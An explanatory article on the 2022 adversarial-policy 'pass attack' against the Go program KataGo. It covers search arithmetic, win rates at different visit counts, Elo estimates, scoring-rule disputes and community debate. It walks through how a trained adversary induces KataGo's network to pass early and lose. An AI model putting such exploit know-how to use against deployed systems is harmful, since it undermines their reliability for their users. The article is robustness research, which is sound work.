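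The following example uses made-up numbers. KataGo, playing White, can either pass or make a move that starts capturing Black's scattered stones. Its policy head gives the pass 90% and the capturing move 10%. The network gives White a 99% chance of winning in every unfinished position. The example groups all of Black's replies other than a pass as "Black plays on". The search follows the formula given earlier for KataGo, and an untried move starts with the average value of the position it would be played from.

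Suppose first that the policy head gives Black's pass a probability of 30%.

| Visit | Line examined | Value for White | Average value of White's pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current position | 0.99 | |
| 2 | White passes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | White passes, Black plays on | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | The same line, one move further | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | White passes, Black passes | 0 | 0.74 |
| 6 | White passes, Black passes | 0 | 0.59 |
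| 7 | White passes, Black passes | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | White passes, Black passes | 0 | 0.42 |
| 9 to 16 | White starts capturing | 0.99 | 0.42 |

After visit 4, the search has tried "Black plays on" twice, so the bonus for that reply has fallen to 1.1 × 0.7 × √2 / 3, or about 0.36. The bonus for Black's untried pass is 1.1 × 0.3 × √2, or about 0.47. The search therefore tries the pass at visit 5 and reaches a game that White has lost. This loss lowers the average value of White's pass from 0.99 to 0.74. The search selects Black's replies by how good they are for Black, so from then on it chooses Black's pass every time it examines White's pass, and each visit adds another zero to the average.

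KataGo would still pass if the search stopped at visit 8. It normally plays the most-visited move, and all seven visits to moves so far have gone to White's pass. Because the pass has a 90% probability, the search keeps returning to it even after its average starts to fall. The search first tries the capture at visit 9, and by visit 16 the capture leads by eight visits to seven. The AlphaZero program that Timbers and colleagues attacked once played a losing pass for the same reason.

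Now suppose the policy head gives Black's pass a probability of only 3%. The search tries "Black plays on" 32 times before it tries Black's pass. A few other visits go to the capture, so the search first reaches the two passes at visit 38, and a search limited to 32 visits would miss them. The loss also has less effect, because it is one of 34 results and lowers the average only from 0.99 to 0.96. The capture does not overtake KataGo's own pass until after visit 80.

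In this simplified setting, if the policy head gives Black's pass a small probability $p$, the search tries about $1/p$ other replies first. A real position has hundreds of possible replies, and KataGo also assigns a lower initial value to moves it has not yet tried, which would further delay finding the pass. The example shows why a few visits may not be enough, but not how many KataGo needs, which depends on the probabilities in real games.

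### Win rates against KataGo with search

Wang and colleagues tested the pass-adversary against Latest at several search settings. The adversary predicted KataGo's moves with either A-MCTS-S, which models KataGo as playing without search, or A-MCTS-R, which runs KataGo's search and is much slower.

| Version of the paper | Adversary's search | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
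| First | A-MCTS-S | 32 | 80% |
| First | A-MCTS-S with 4,096 visits | 64 | 54% |
| First | A-MCTS-R | 32 | over 99% |
| First | A-MCTS-R | 64 | 49% |
| First | A-MCTS-R | 128 | under 10% |
| Revised | A-MCTS-S with 200 visits | no search | 100% |
| Revised | A-MCTS-S with 200 visits | 8 | 15.3% |
| Revised | A-MCTS-R with 200 visits | 8 | 87.8% |
| Revised | A-MCTS-R with 200 visits | 16 | 8% |
| Revised | either, with 200 visits | 32 or more | no success |

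In both versions, the attack fails once KataGo searches enough, but the amount of search needed is very different. At 32 visits, the adversary using A-MCTS-R wins nearly every game in the first version but fails in the revised version.

At 8 visits, the adversary's success depends heavily on predicting KataGo correctly. In the revised figures, its win rate against the same victim, using the same network, rises from 15.3% with A-MCTS-S to 87.8% when it simulates KataGo's search. KataGo with 8 visits evidently still passes too early in some positions, and the adversary can steer toward them if it can predict which ones they are. With A-MCTS-S, it predicts passes that an 8-visit search would avoid.

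More search by the adversary does not make up for a wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues gave A-MCTS-S a larger search budget against KataGo with 8 visits, and its win rate did not improve. The project's website, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls 8 visits "around the limit" of what the pass-adversary can exploit. In the sample games there, the adversary wins with its usual corner strategy but loses when KataGo keeps playing until the board fills up.

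The scripted opponents fail at even lower visit counts. None of them works well against Latest once it has at least 4 visits, and the older checkpoint cp127 also becomes much harder for them to beat with that much search.

The pass-adversary in these tests trained only against victims without search, so an adversary trained against a searching KataGo might be able to beat it at higher levels of search. Results from Timbers and colleagues give some reason to think so. Timbers and colleagues gradually increased the victim's search during training, and their adversary won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. AlphaZero is a different program, however, so this doesn't show that the same training would work against KataGo.

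### Why did the figures fall?

The revised paper gives the lower win rates without mentioning the earlier ones or explaining the change. Training length does not appear to be the reason, since the first version describes an adversary trained for 34 million time steps and FAR AI lists 34.1 million for the adversary in its sample games.

David Wu had reason to doubt the first set of figures soon after they appeared. He reportedly reproduced part of the result, finding that the network without search tended to give passing a higher probability in positions from the published games. But when he let KataGo search even a tiny amount in positions where the published records showed it passing, it did not favor passing.

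Go programmers discussed three possible explanations. KataGo might have changed since the version the researchers used. The researchers might have broken something when they modified the program for their experiments. Or KataGo's own code for playing matches between programs might contain a bug, which Wu reportedly considered quite plausible. Nobody is on record as confirming any of these.

A later KataGo release changed how the search handles passes. Its release notes, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, describe making the search more aware of whether the rules require players to capture dead stones before the game ends. The notes attribute this change to a rare oddity that had appeared in recent versions only a week or two earlier. They do not mention the pass attack, so although the change sounds related, they are no evidence for why the attack's win rate fell.

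Wu's report and the revised figures both indicate that KataGo needs much less search to avoid the error than the first version claimed, but they may differ on how much is enough. Wu reportedly saw no losing passes with even a tiny search, while in the revised paper the pass-adversary still wins 87.8% of its games at 8 visits. However, Wu checked positions from games that had already been published, whereas an adversary using A-MCTS-R can look for new positions in which an 8-visit search goes wrong.

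### How strong is KataGo at these settings?

A win rate against KataGo at a given number of visits means little unless we know how well KataGo plays with that many visits. Wang and colleagues estimate its strength using Elo ratings, which predict how often each of two players will win from the difference between their ratings. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to win about ten games for every one lost. The best human player was rated 3,845 at the time.

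| KataGo's search | Estimated rating | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,738 | Top-100 European player, or a weak professional |
| 8 visits | 3,063 | Top 500 in the world |
| 512 visits | 4,500 | Far above any human |

The researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. In the first version of the paper, they ranked KataGo with 64 visits among the top 20 players in the world.

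The European comparison comes from KGS, an online Go server, where three bots running a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th. The human players listed near them ranked anywhere from 6th to 78th in Europe, so KGS rank is only a rough guide to strength. Wang and colleagues add that people may play less seriously there than in tournaments, and that some may cheat with an AI. But a person can also play the same bot repeatedly and learn how it plays, which would make the bot look weaker than it is.

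The Elo estimate doesn't use KGS. It connects KataGo to human players through a series of other programs:

1. ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 visits, had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The researchers assume that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which gives it a rating of at least 4,245. A later version of ELF was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
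2. Wu's original KataGo was slightly stronger than this later ELF when both used 1,600 visits. The researchers assume that the two would also be about equal at 80,000.
3. By extrapolation, reducing the original KataGo from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points.
4. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the original KataGo with 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points lower.

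Subtracting 834 and 823 from 4,395 gives 2,738. The researchers then add the rating gains they measured from search, about 325 points for 8 visits and 1,762 for 512 visits.

The first step is the least certain. Winning 20 games out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, and not all of the opponents were among the very top players. An intermediate revision of the paper left out the 150 points for the later ELF, so it rated KataGo with 8 visits at 2,913, in the world's top 750 instead of the top 500.

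This matters most for the claim that KataGo becomes superhuman at 128 visits. If each doubling between 8 and 512 visits adds the same number of points, KataGo's rating at 128 visits is about 4,020, which is 175 points above the best human. Without the extra 150 points, the lead shrinks to about 25 points. At 512 visits KataGo would still be about 500 points ahead, so the claim that it is superhuman with a few hundred visits is much safer than the claim that it becomes superhuman at exactly 128.

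The calculation also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. The pass-adversary violates this because it beats KataGo when KataGo plays without search, but loses to a novice. The ratings can still be useful for ordinary opponents. However, the gains from search were measured in games between KataGo networks, and the calculation assumes they would be equally large against people.

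### The original claim

The first version's abstract described the attack as the first to succeed, without hand-built help, against a Go program at the level of a top human professional. Wang and colleagues' two workshop abstracts report win rates above 80% and above 50% against "near-superhuman" KataGo but do not give the number of visits. The lower figure is consistent with the adversary's 54% win rate against KataGo with 64 visits, the setting rated among the world's top 20.

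The revised results do not support either figure for the pass-adversary, which now has no success at 32 visits, let alone 64. The strongest KataGo setting it still beats in most games is 8 visits, which the researchers estimate is still professional strength. The original title's "professional-level" therefore remains defensible, but the claim of near-superhuman strength does not. The revised paper's title says "Superhuman", but that claim is based on the cyclic attack.

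The win rate above 99% against KataGo without search is unaffected, and Wu's check supports the finding that the network is at fault. But people seldom use KataGo without search. According to a message from Wu quoted in the revised paper, KataGo used 1,500 visits for full searches and 250 for smaller ones in the public training run. The pass-adversary stops working at far fewer visits than either. The dispute over the result is partly about whether an error that a small search removes should count as a serious flaw.

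### Another attack on KataGo with little search

In *Are AlphaZero-like agents robust to adversarial perturbations?*, Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues (2022) describe a different weakness in KataGo at low search settings. Adding two carefully chosen moves to a board position made KataGo play badly with up to 50 visits. The added moves barely affected who was winning, according to KataGo's longer, more reliable search with 800 visits.

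Wang and colleagues give two reasons not to treat this as a realistic attack. First, KataGo's network takes recent moves as input along with the board, so the altered record gives it an unusual input in which KataGo appears to have just chosen a poor move. Second, an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves, which the pass-adversary cannot do, would have easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign.

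## Was KataGo tested under the rules it was trained on?

KataGo was tested under rules it had trained on, but it had also trained under other rules, including some that would have made the same early pass correct. People on both sides of the 2022 argument described the rules inaccurately.

### The rules in the experiments

Wang and colleagues scored their games under KataGo's version of Tromp-Taylor rules with a setting called SelfPlayOpts turned on. According to an earlier version of KataGo's rules page, this setting removes any stones inside the opponent's pass-alive territory before scoring. It also ends the game without any passes once every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or pass-alive territory.

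SelfPlayOpts is meant to shorten self-play games, and the page describes it as compatible with the ordinary rules for all practical purposes. That is true if both players finish the game properly, because the owner of pass-alive territory can capture enemy stones there at any time, and removing them automatically only skips some moves. But if the owner passes while the stones are still there, they count under plain Tromp-Taylor rules but not under the modified rules.

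The modification did not help against the pass-adversary because KataGo's territory was not pass-alive. Pass-alive territory needs a wall that can never be captured and at most one point inside that doesn't touch it. If a wall is safe because it has two eyes elsewhere, a 3×3 square inside it qualifies because only the center point doesn't touch the wall, but a 4×4 square has four such points and doesn't qualify. KataGo usually surrounds a much larger area, with walls that have no eyes. In xutw21's Reddit thread, Gleave described a published game in which Black could have captured White's stones if White had kept passing.

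Plain and modified Tromp-Taylor rules therefore give the same winner. KataGo's other area-scoring options matter little. One deducts two points from a player for each separate living area, and another gives half a point to the first player to pass. In the earlier 9×9 example, using both would reduce Black's winning margin from 6.5 points to 4.

In November 2022, the researchers called these rules simply "Tromp-Taylor". Gleave wrote in the Reddit discussion that they had always used Tromp-Taylor in evaluation, and only later mentioned SelfPlayOpts. The project's *Pass attack* page still refers to the "standard Tromp-Taylor ruleset". The appendix to the revised paper gives the exact rules.

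Neither KataGo's training rules nor the test rules required players to capture stones inside pass-alive territory. Because of the imprecise name, Pelrine at first thought that the tests did require this, and that the difference explained the whole exploit.

Tromp-Taylor rules are common in computer Go research, but Gleave's further claim that they are the standard for evaluation in computer Go was too strong. Notes on Go from the University of Alberta use a version of them, and Wu used plain Tromp-Taylor rules to test KataGo against other programs. (In those tests, a program resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 2%, so many games probably never reached a final count.) But Weddslist's tournament rules for computer events on the KGS server specify Chinese rules and note that many other computer Go events do the same. They also encourage programs to play on until the status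 of every group is clear, filling their own territory if necessary, so an early pass like KataGo's would also have gone against their advice.

### Who would have won under other rules?

The table uses the earlier 9×9 position, in which White is KataGo, Black is the pass-adversary and both have just passed.

| Rules | What happens to Black's scattered stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Tromp-Taylor | They count as alive | Black by 6.5 |
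| Modified Tromp-Taylor | They count as alive, because White's area is not pass-alive | Black by 6.5 |
| KataGo's territory scoring, if White captures them in the clean-up | White captures them after the first two passes | White by 46.5 |
| KataGo's territory scoring, if both players keep passing | They stay on the board | Black by 5.5 |
| Human practice | The players agree that they are dead and remove them | White by 45.5 under area scoring or 46.5 under territory scoring |

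Under territory scoring, which is used in Japan, players score for the empty points they surround and the stones they capture, but not for their own stones on the board. Playing inside their own territory therefore loses them a point, which it doesn't under area scoring, so they should normally leave dead stones where they are and pass.

This makes territory scoring hard to automate, because something other than ordinary play has to determine which stones are dead. In the 2017 forum thread *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, Robert Jasiek argued that ordinary play and the playing out of dead stones need different rules.

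According to KataGo's current rules page, its territory scoring adds two clean-up phases, with different rules, after the ordinary game. The first changes the rules on ko, a situation in which players could otherwise keep recapturing the same stone, and gives any affected positions time to settle. The second also gives players a point for every move, so they can capture dead stones without losing points for playing in their own territory. The player who did not make the last pass moves first, which would be KataGo in a game against the pass-adversary.

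KataGo would therefore get another chance in the clean-up, but it would still lose if it passed throughout, as the table shows. Wang and colleagues scored all their games by area, so their results don't show what KataGo would do in the clean-up without search.

The *go rules comparison matrix*, a table on the Online Go Server, covers six rulesets for human players. In four, the players agree on which stones are dead, while the Japanese and Korean rulesets have their own procedures for removing stones. The Go players who defended KataGo were right that it would have won the sample games under human rules, because the scattered stones were dead.

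But the researchers could not have run the matches this way just by choosing a different KataGo ruleset. Wang and colleagues point out that every ruleset KataGo supports scores the board automatically. Even its territory scoring, which closely follows Japanese rules, replaces discussion with more moves.

### How much did KataGo train on these rules?

In the Reddit discussion, Gleave cited Wu's 2019 paper to support his account of the training rules. Every self-play game in the training run Wu describes used modified Tromp-Taylor rules, with random changes to komi, the ko rule and whether players could capture their own stones.

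The network the researchers attacked came from a later run. According to KataGo's training history, a run from December 2019 to June 2020 added Japanese rules. The public run that produced Latest continued from there, starting on 28 November 2020 according to KataGo's training site. By then the rules varied much more. Wang and colleagues report that training switched randomly between area and territory scoring and varied the extra scoring options. Gleave's statement that KataGo was "primarily trained" with Tromp-Taylor rules therefore fits the 2019 run better than the network he attacked.

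Wang and colleagues say that modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up a plurality of the training data, meaning that no other combination of settings was more common. In a private message they quote, Wu estimated the share at "a few %". He thought it would be about 10%, or as much as 20%, if one also counted games that differed only in details such as ko and self-capture, which should not affect this exploit.

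A few percent of games can be a plurality because the games are split among many combinations of rules. KataGo's rules page lists three ko rules, two self-capture rules, three ways of taxing territory and three scoring options (area, area plus a half-point for passing first, and territory). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. If all were equally common, each would account for about 1.9% of games, and the six that share any given scoring option and tax rule would together account for about 11%. These rough figures are close to Wu's estimates, although the combinations may not have been equally common.

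These numbers contradict the claim that KataGo never trained on the test rules. Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest's training used 56.6 million games, and even 2% of that is more than a million. Games under other area-scoring rules were also relevant, because an early pass of this kind would lose those games. If all 54 combinations were equally common, two thirds of the games would have used area scoring.

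The figures do not settle the earlier question of how often KataGo trained on positions like the ones that the pass-adversary creates. Even when such positions came up in self-play, Wu's method in 2019 would have used only some of them, because it kept fewer training examples from one-sided positions. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning had stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo became less likely to record a position for training. If $p$ is that chance, the probability of recording it was

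$$0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \frac{p}{0.05}$$

At $p = 0.005$, this is 19%. KataGo's value head estimated the pass-adversary's chance of winning at less than 0.5% in the 250 games discussed earlier, so self-play training would have recorded fewer than one in five comparable positions that were otherwise eligible. This procedure is from the 2019 run, and later runs may have changed it.

### Did KataGo know which rules applied?

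KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, although one Reddit commenter objected that KataGo did not know it was playing under Tromp-Taylor rules. In Wu's 2019 paper, this input covers komi, ko and self-capture, but does not distinguish area from territory scoring, because all games in that run used area scoring. Wang and colleagues state that the later network also receives the scoring method and the other options, but for this they cite Wu's 2019 list of inputs, which predates those additions.

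The scoring-method input gives the network the information it needs but does not guarantee a correct response in every position. The network has to learn from its training games which rule differences affect the next move.

The same commenter claimed that KataGo's own estimate of who was winning, rather than the final count, decided about 90% of the training games. Wu's paper contradicts this for the 2019 run. To save time, KataGo searched less once a game looked hopeless, but it still finished the game, and the final board determined the result.

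### The options for human opponents

KataGo has several features that make it more convenient to play against. The setting friendlyPassOk makes it more likely to pass when a few simple tests suggest that the game is nearly over. KataGo can also propose dead stones on online Go servers, using its network's predictions about which stones will survive. Without such features, a person might have to sit through dozens of pointless moves after the result was clear.

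Some people suspected that these features had caused the early passes. Wang and colleagues report that they turned all of them off. They ran most of their games with KataGo's `match` command, which plays copies of KataGo against each other and does not support the human-style features. A smaller number, including the games against people and the tests with 10 million visits, used the `gtp` command, which connects KataGo to other programs and to human players. For those games, the researchers set the same modified Tromp-Taylor rules and disabled the human-style options.

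This is the researchers' own account, but others can check it because the code is published. Gleave also said on Reddit that turning off friendly passing made KataGo harder to exploit. If so, the researchers chose a setting that made their attack more difficult.

These settings also rule out another explanation from the Reddit discussion, that KataGo passed correctly and then failed to mark Black's stones as dead. Neither player marks dead stones under the experiments' rules, so KataGo would have had to capture Black's stones before the game ended.

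The komi of 6.5 was not unusual either, since KataGo trained with values that averaged 7 and usually fell within a point of that.

### Could KataGo have learned to pass early under other rules?

Turning off friendlyPassOk changes how KataGo uses its network but not what the network learned. Wang and colleagues do not clearly separate the two. In their appendix, they consider whether KataGo passes early because it "has learned or is configured" to play more like a human, and they reject this because the optional features were off. That rules out configuration, but KataGo could still have learned the habit during training.

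Training games under territory scoring are one possible source of the mistake. In those games, KataGo should usually pass while the opponent's dead stones are still on the board, because it can capture them in the clean-up without losing points. The same board could arise in a game against the pass-adversary, where passing would lose. The network could distinguish the two cases only by the input for the scoring method. If it gives that input too little weight in unfamiliar positions, it may pass under area scoring as though a clean-up were still to come.

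KataGo could also have learned the habit from games under modified Tromp-Taylor rules, where a player can safely leave enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. The network may have learned to recognize such territory by its general appearance and then treated KataGo's large, loose area the same way. Its input includes precomputed pass-alive areas, which should help it tell the two apart, but it might not rely on them enough.

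The network's large errors in predicting the score fit two explanations. It may have predicted a large win because it counted the scattered stones as already dead, or because it predicted that the pass-adversary would play on, leaving KataGo time to capture them. In the second case, the main mistake would be failing to predict the second pass, and other scoring rules might have little to do with it.

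Giving the network the same positions with different scoring inputs could help test whether its passing is a tendency carried over from territory scoring. That explanation would be more plausible if the probability of passing hardly changed, whereas a much lower probability under area scoring would show that the network's passing depends at least partly on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues' discussion of the rules includes no such comparison.

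Another test would be to attack a network from the 2019 run, which never used territory scoring. The networks and training data from that run are public. If one of those networks also passed early against a newly trained adversary, territory scoring could not be necessary for the mistake. If the attack failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the 2019 networks also differ from Latest in size and length of training.

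## Is the early pass a real blind spot or a win on a technicality?

The early pass is both a real blind spot and a win on a technicality. The pass-adversary wins only because the rules count hopeless stones, but KataGo's network also misjudges positions that its own search judges correctly under the same rules. Most people who argued about the result on Reddit, LessWrong and the Online Go Server (OGS) forum in November 2022 stressed one of these facts and played down the other.

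### "They just beat the server, or the ruleset"

Many Go players thought KataGo had made no mistake. In xutw21's Reddit thread, one commenter called the result a defect in counting and said the pass was correct because all the stones inside White's territory were dead. Another, who claimed a rank of 6 dan, had never heard of the ruleset and called the research an insult to the Go community.

The OGS thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022) began with a worry that players might use the trick to raise their ranks. Another member soon reported that the server scored the sample game properly under Chinese rules, and wrote that the researchers hadn't really beaten KataGo: "they just beat the server, or the ruleset or whichever it is". The researchers partly concede this on FAR AI's page about the attack, which describes KataGo's confidence that it will win as "in a way" right, since capturing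 most of the stones would be simple.

The Go players were right that the stones were dead, but that doesn't make the pass correct. One Reddit commenter said a person in KataGo's place would pass, tell the opponent that the stones are obviously dead, and resume play if the opponent disagreed. Passing in this position is safe between people because either side can refuse to end the game there. In the experiments, the second pass was final, so KataGo lost the game by passing.

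A LessWrong commenter who plays a lot of Go argued that KataGo had passed because it correctly inferred that it was winning and could not improve its chances, so the adversary had beaten a program that was playing a different game. Someone replied that KataGo stops making this pass when it searches more. That is a strong answer because more search does not change the rules, so it would have given KataGo no reason to avoid the pass if it had been playing to win under human rules. The commenter accepted this and concluded that KataGo was playing badly in unfamiliar positions.

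The researchers' attempts to copy the attack by hand also count against the idea that only the scoring matters. If only the scoring mattered, anyone could win by leaving dead stones around the board. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report limited success, and only with friendlyPassOk turned on, a setting that was off in their experiments. They suggest the adversary may be doing something subtler than its basic strategy. They don't say how many games they tried, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the mixed results of the scripted opponents described earlier.

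Another Reddit commenter compared the paper to a bug report, arguing that any program will behave strangely in some very rare cases, which its developers can patch. Gleave agreed that the attack could look "a little contrived" and said it offered no new insight into Go. He was interested in why self-play had not found and fixed the weakness. He argued that if self-play can miss a mistake that an opponent can punish with a single pass, it may also miss subtler ones.

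The mistake may not have been entirely new. In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had known of it, although many professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo. In the OGS thread, a former moderator recalled a cheat who had used several accounts to exploit a bot by provoking it into passing too early. The moderator shut down the related bots for a few days until someone found a fairly easy fix. Another member claimed to have used the trick against Leela Zero, an older Go program, more than a year before. The moderator withheld the technical details, and OGS lets players remove dead stones, so the cheat's method may have differed from the one in the paper.

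### Was KataGo trained to avoid this pass?

Tony Wang conceded on LessWrong that the adversary wins on a technicality, but said it was one that KataGo "was trained to be aware of". His reason was that the network trains by imitating KataGo's search, which avoids the pass.

The commenter who disputed this preferred to say that KataGo was *programmed* to be aware of the technicality. The program contains the scoring rule, so a short search finds the loss. The commenter was unsure whether the network itself ever had a chance to learn the technicality, and thought such positions might be too rare in self-play to teach it much.

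Wang and the commenter used "trained to" in different senses. Wang meant that the training procedure would have corrected the pass if the network had played it in such a position, while the commenter meant that enough such positions had come up in training for the network to learn from them. The first can be true without the second, because search produces a training example only for a position that comes up in a game.

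Late in the Reddit thread, a user called ummicantthinkof1 suggested that the search that protects KataGo from this trick might also keep such positions out of its training data. Suppose one copy of KataGo considers scattering stones in the other's territory to induce an early pass. Its search finds that the opponent would not pass, so it plays elsewhere. The position then never occurs, and the network never trains on it.

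Gleave expected imitation to work better than that. He wrote that, to the extent that it succeeds, the network without search should play about as well as an earlier version with search, so it should not be especially vulnerable.

Another commenter in the thread thought such positions were rare because the losing side in self-play keeps playing instead of passing until there is nowhere left to play, and by then most dead stones have been captured. This is plausible, since a player who is behind gains nothing by ending the game, but the commenter gave no data.

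Games against the scripted opponents provide a little evidence for Wang's position. The older checkpoint cp127 lost every game to two of them, whereas Latest lost fewer than half of its games to the most successful one. Latest had trained on many more self-play games, so ordinary self-play may have been teaching the network to avoid some early passes. But Latest is also a larger network, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

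KataGo's self-play records could settle the matter. A researcher would look through games under area scoring for positions in which the player to move would lose if both sides passed at once but would win by playing on. The Tromp-Taylor count identifies the first condition mechanically, and a long search by KataGo would be a good test of the second. The researcher would then compare the probability of passing that the network had been trained to imitate with the probability that the finished network gives. There are three likely results:

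- If there are many such positions and the network still passes in them, it has failed to learn something it was taught, as Wang believed.
- If there are very few, the training rule was sound but the network had almost nothing to learn it from.
- If there are many and the network handles them well, but it still passes against the pass-adversary, then something about the adversary's own positions must mislead it.

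The third result would be the most worrying for anyone hoping to fix the network with more of the same training.

### The driver and the dummies

Wang's critic explained the network's failure by comparing it to a driver on a road scattered with fairly realistic models of children, where about one in a thousand of the figures is a real child. KataGo without search is like a tired driver who acts mostly on instinct, stops worrying about the models, and eventually hits a child. KataGo with search is like an alert driver who notices signs of life and starts checking. The laws of physics were the same when both drivers learned to drive, but nobody prepared them for this road.

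The commenter did not think that such an accident would show a fault in how people learn to drive. Instructors could put models of children on the road during lessons, but drivers who had learned to watch for them might overlook more common dangers or drive too slowly everywhere. Similarly, KataGo could learn to recognize the trick, but it would have to use part of its network for this and might play worse in other situations. It could also pass less readily in general, which would annoy human opponents.

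The commenter had no measurements of how much network capacity it takes to recognize the danger. The pass-adversary's network predicts the results of these games accurately and is far smaller than KataGo's, so the amount may be small. But the smaller network doesn't also have to play good Go, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The argument also depends on the road being rare. An instructor can ignore a situation that almost no driver will meet, but an opponent who has found a weakness can recreate that situation in every game, as the pass-adversary did almost every time. Gleave wrote on Reddit that an adversary isn't limited to what a system's designers expect. KataGo loses one game when it is wrong, so the commenter's view that the problem isn't worth fixing is reasonable. That view would be harder to defend for a system that does more damage when it fails.

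### Is the network without search still KataGo?

People who followed the discussion among Go programmers reported on LessWrong that David Wu was untroubled by the attack. He reportedly thought that it worked only in artificial situations and that search was a perfectly good fix, since it solved the problem almost completely. One of these commenters added, apparently speaking for themselves and not quoting Wu, that nobody should worry about mistakes by the policy head, because its job is to propose moves for the search and not to play well on its own.

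Wu's comments on Reddit, posted under his own username, were more favorable. He called the research good and interesting overall. He mainly criticized the phrase "near-superhuman" for KataGo with 64 visits. He pointed out that this estimate came from ordinary games and that there was no reason to expect the same strength in positions this unusual.

A sharper critic, whose comments survive only in Gleave's quotations, said the researchers had removed all the failsafes, put the system in an unfamiliar situation and then reported that it failed. Gleave called part of this criticism fair. He distinguished programs meant to run without search from programs like KataGo, in which the network is one component, and agreed that his team had tested KataGo as if it were meant to run without search.

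He still thought the test was informative. Some Go bots play people without search, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, had no search at all. Search is also less useful when there are too many possible actions, or when a program can't predict what its actions will do. Wu replied that people manage to think ahead in such conditions. He suspected that any general fix would involve something like search, just as a person who misreads an optical illusion can correct the mistake after a second or two of thought.

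Gleave also argued that search cannot make up for a badly mistaken network. A search can rarely reach the end of a game, so it relies on the value head to evaluate the unfinished positions where it stops. If those evaluations are wrong, searching more makes the errors less serious but does not remove them.

This is a good argument in general, but it hardly applies to the early pass, because search reaches a final score after only two moves and can correct the mistake very easily. The pass attack is therefore good evidence that KataGo's network is unreliable, but poor evidence about KataGo as people normally use it. When Gleave asked his critic what result would be convincing, he suggested a win against 600 visits, or against 10,000 to 100,000, and the pass-adversary has never come close to either.

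### Did KataGo do what its users wanted?

ChristianKl, a LessWrong user, argued that KataGo deserved congratulations for passing once the game was decided, as people who play against it want, even though this made it lose under the computer rules. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. ChristianKl thought KataGo had avoided this problem by playing the game people care about instead of exploiting a scoring rule that exists because it is easy to compute.

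Another commenter answered that KataGo had not been trained to do this. Its objective is to win under whatever rules apply, and its friendlier passing was turned off. ChristianKl then downloaded KataGo, watched it play a game, and reported that under area scoring it captured only as many dead stones as it needed to win. ChristianKl suggested that KataGo might have passed too early because it gave too little weight to its margin of victory.

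That explanation does not work, because capturing the scattered stones decides who wins against the pass-adversary. A program optimized only for winning should therefore still capture them. ChristianKl later added a note to the original comment saying the situation was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

KataGo's predictions are also evidence against the idea that it gives up a win to suit its users. Its value head rated the game as almost certainly won after the pass, whereas a program that knowingly gave up a win would predict a loss. KataGo's behavior also changes with the amount of search, which presumably doesn't affect what a human opponent wants.

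A weaker version of the idea is still defensible. Wang's critic rather liked it, and observed that KataGo had ended up easier for people to play against and slightly easier to exploit. An OGS member similarly thought that forcing KataGo to capture every dead stone would make it less fun to play and less useful for analyzing games. Any benefit to users, however, is a side effect. The critic noted that in comparisons with other AI systems, an unplanned habit like this may not look so fortunate.

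ChristianKl proposed giving area scoring a clean-up phase like the one KataGo already has for territory scoring. This change to the rules would stop the pass-adversary from winning, but it would not correct the network's mistake.

### Could it happen in other games?

Wang and colleagues concede in the first version of their paper that the attack depends on how Go ends. They accept that this failure would not occur in chess, because checkmate clearly ends the game. They also acknowledge that Go programs may be easier to exploit than programs for other games. Gleave said on Reddit that the team planned to try a similar attack on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program.

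The Reddit user ummicantthinkof1 also thought the passing rule mattered because it ends the game before KataGo can recover from strange play. Go programs often play strangely when they are far ahead, filling in their own territory or letting groups die. They seldom lose as a result, because as their lead shrinks the position becomes more like the ones they trained on, and they start playing well again. With two passes, the game goes directly from an unfamiliar position to the final count. The commenter concluded that KataGo might have no other weakness of this kind, because most opponents who confuse it by playing badly would have to go through normal positions before they could win.

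Wu gave examples to the contrary. One was an opening pattern known as Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which is famous for its complexity. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably other programs misjudged many of its variations because they had not explored them enough in self-play, and human players who had studied those variations could exploit this. KataGo avoids the problem only because its developers also trained it on variations that people had selected. Wu also said that perhaps once every couple of professional games, KataGo misses a major tactic that the players have evaluated correctly, even when it examines tens of thousands of positions.

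None of this involves passing or an unusual scoring rule. Wu concluded that AlphaZero's training method makes a program superhuman only in positions that resemble those from self-play, and that self-play may not cover all the important parts of the game. If he is right, the early pass is specific to games that end like Go, but the kind of training gap behind it can occur in other games too.

### How opinion changed

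Early press reports mostly described the result as a blind spot. An Ars Technica article, excerpted in Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs*, says the adversary takes advantage of KataGo's "blind spots" with moves outside its training set. Mind Matters' *The Game-Playing AI Does Not Always Win, It Turns Out*, which relays a report from Vice, calls the blind spots "known", though the researchers had claimed the opposite. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the adversary tricks KataGo into deciding too soon that it has won.

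Synced's *Befuddling AI Go Systems*, a more cautious account, reports that the machine-learning and Go communities had questioned the result, and that critics expected the tactic to lose disastrously under more common rules. One reader commented below the article that KataGo had passed because the games were finished.

Some specialists thought the weakness was real but unsurprising. A critic who studies interacting agents wrote on Twitter that textbooks already explain why simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail. The experiment was still informative, because the theory alone can't be used to predict how easily someone could find such a weakness in a particular strong program.

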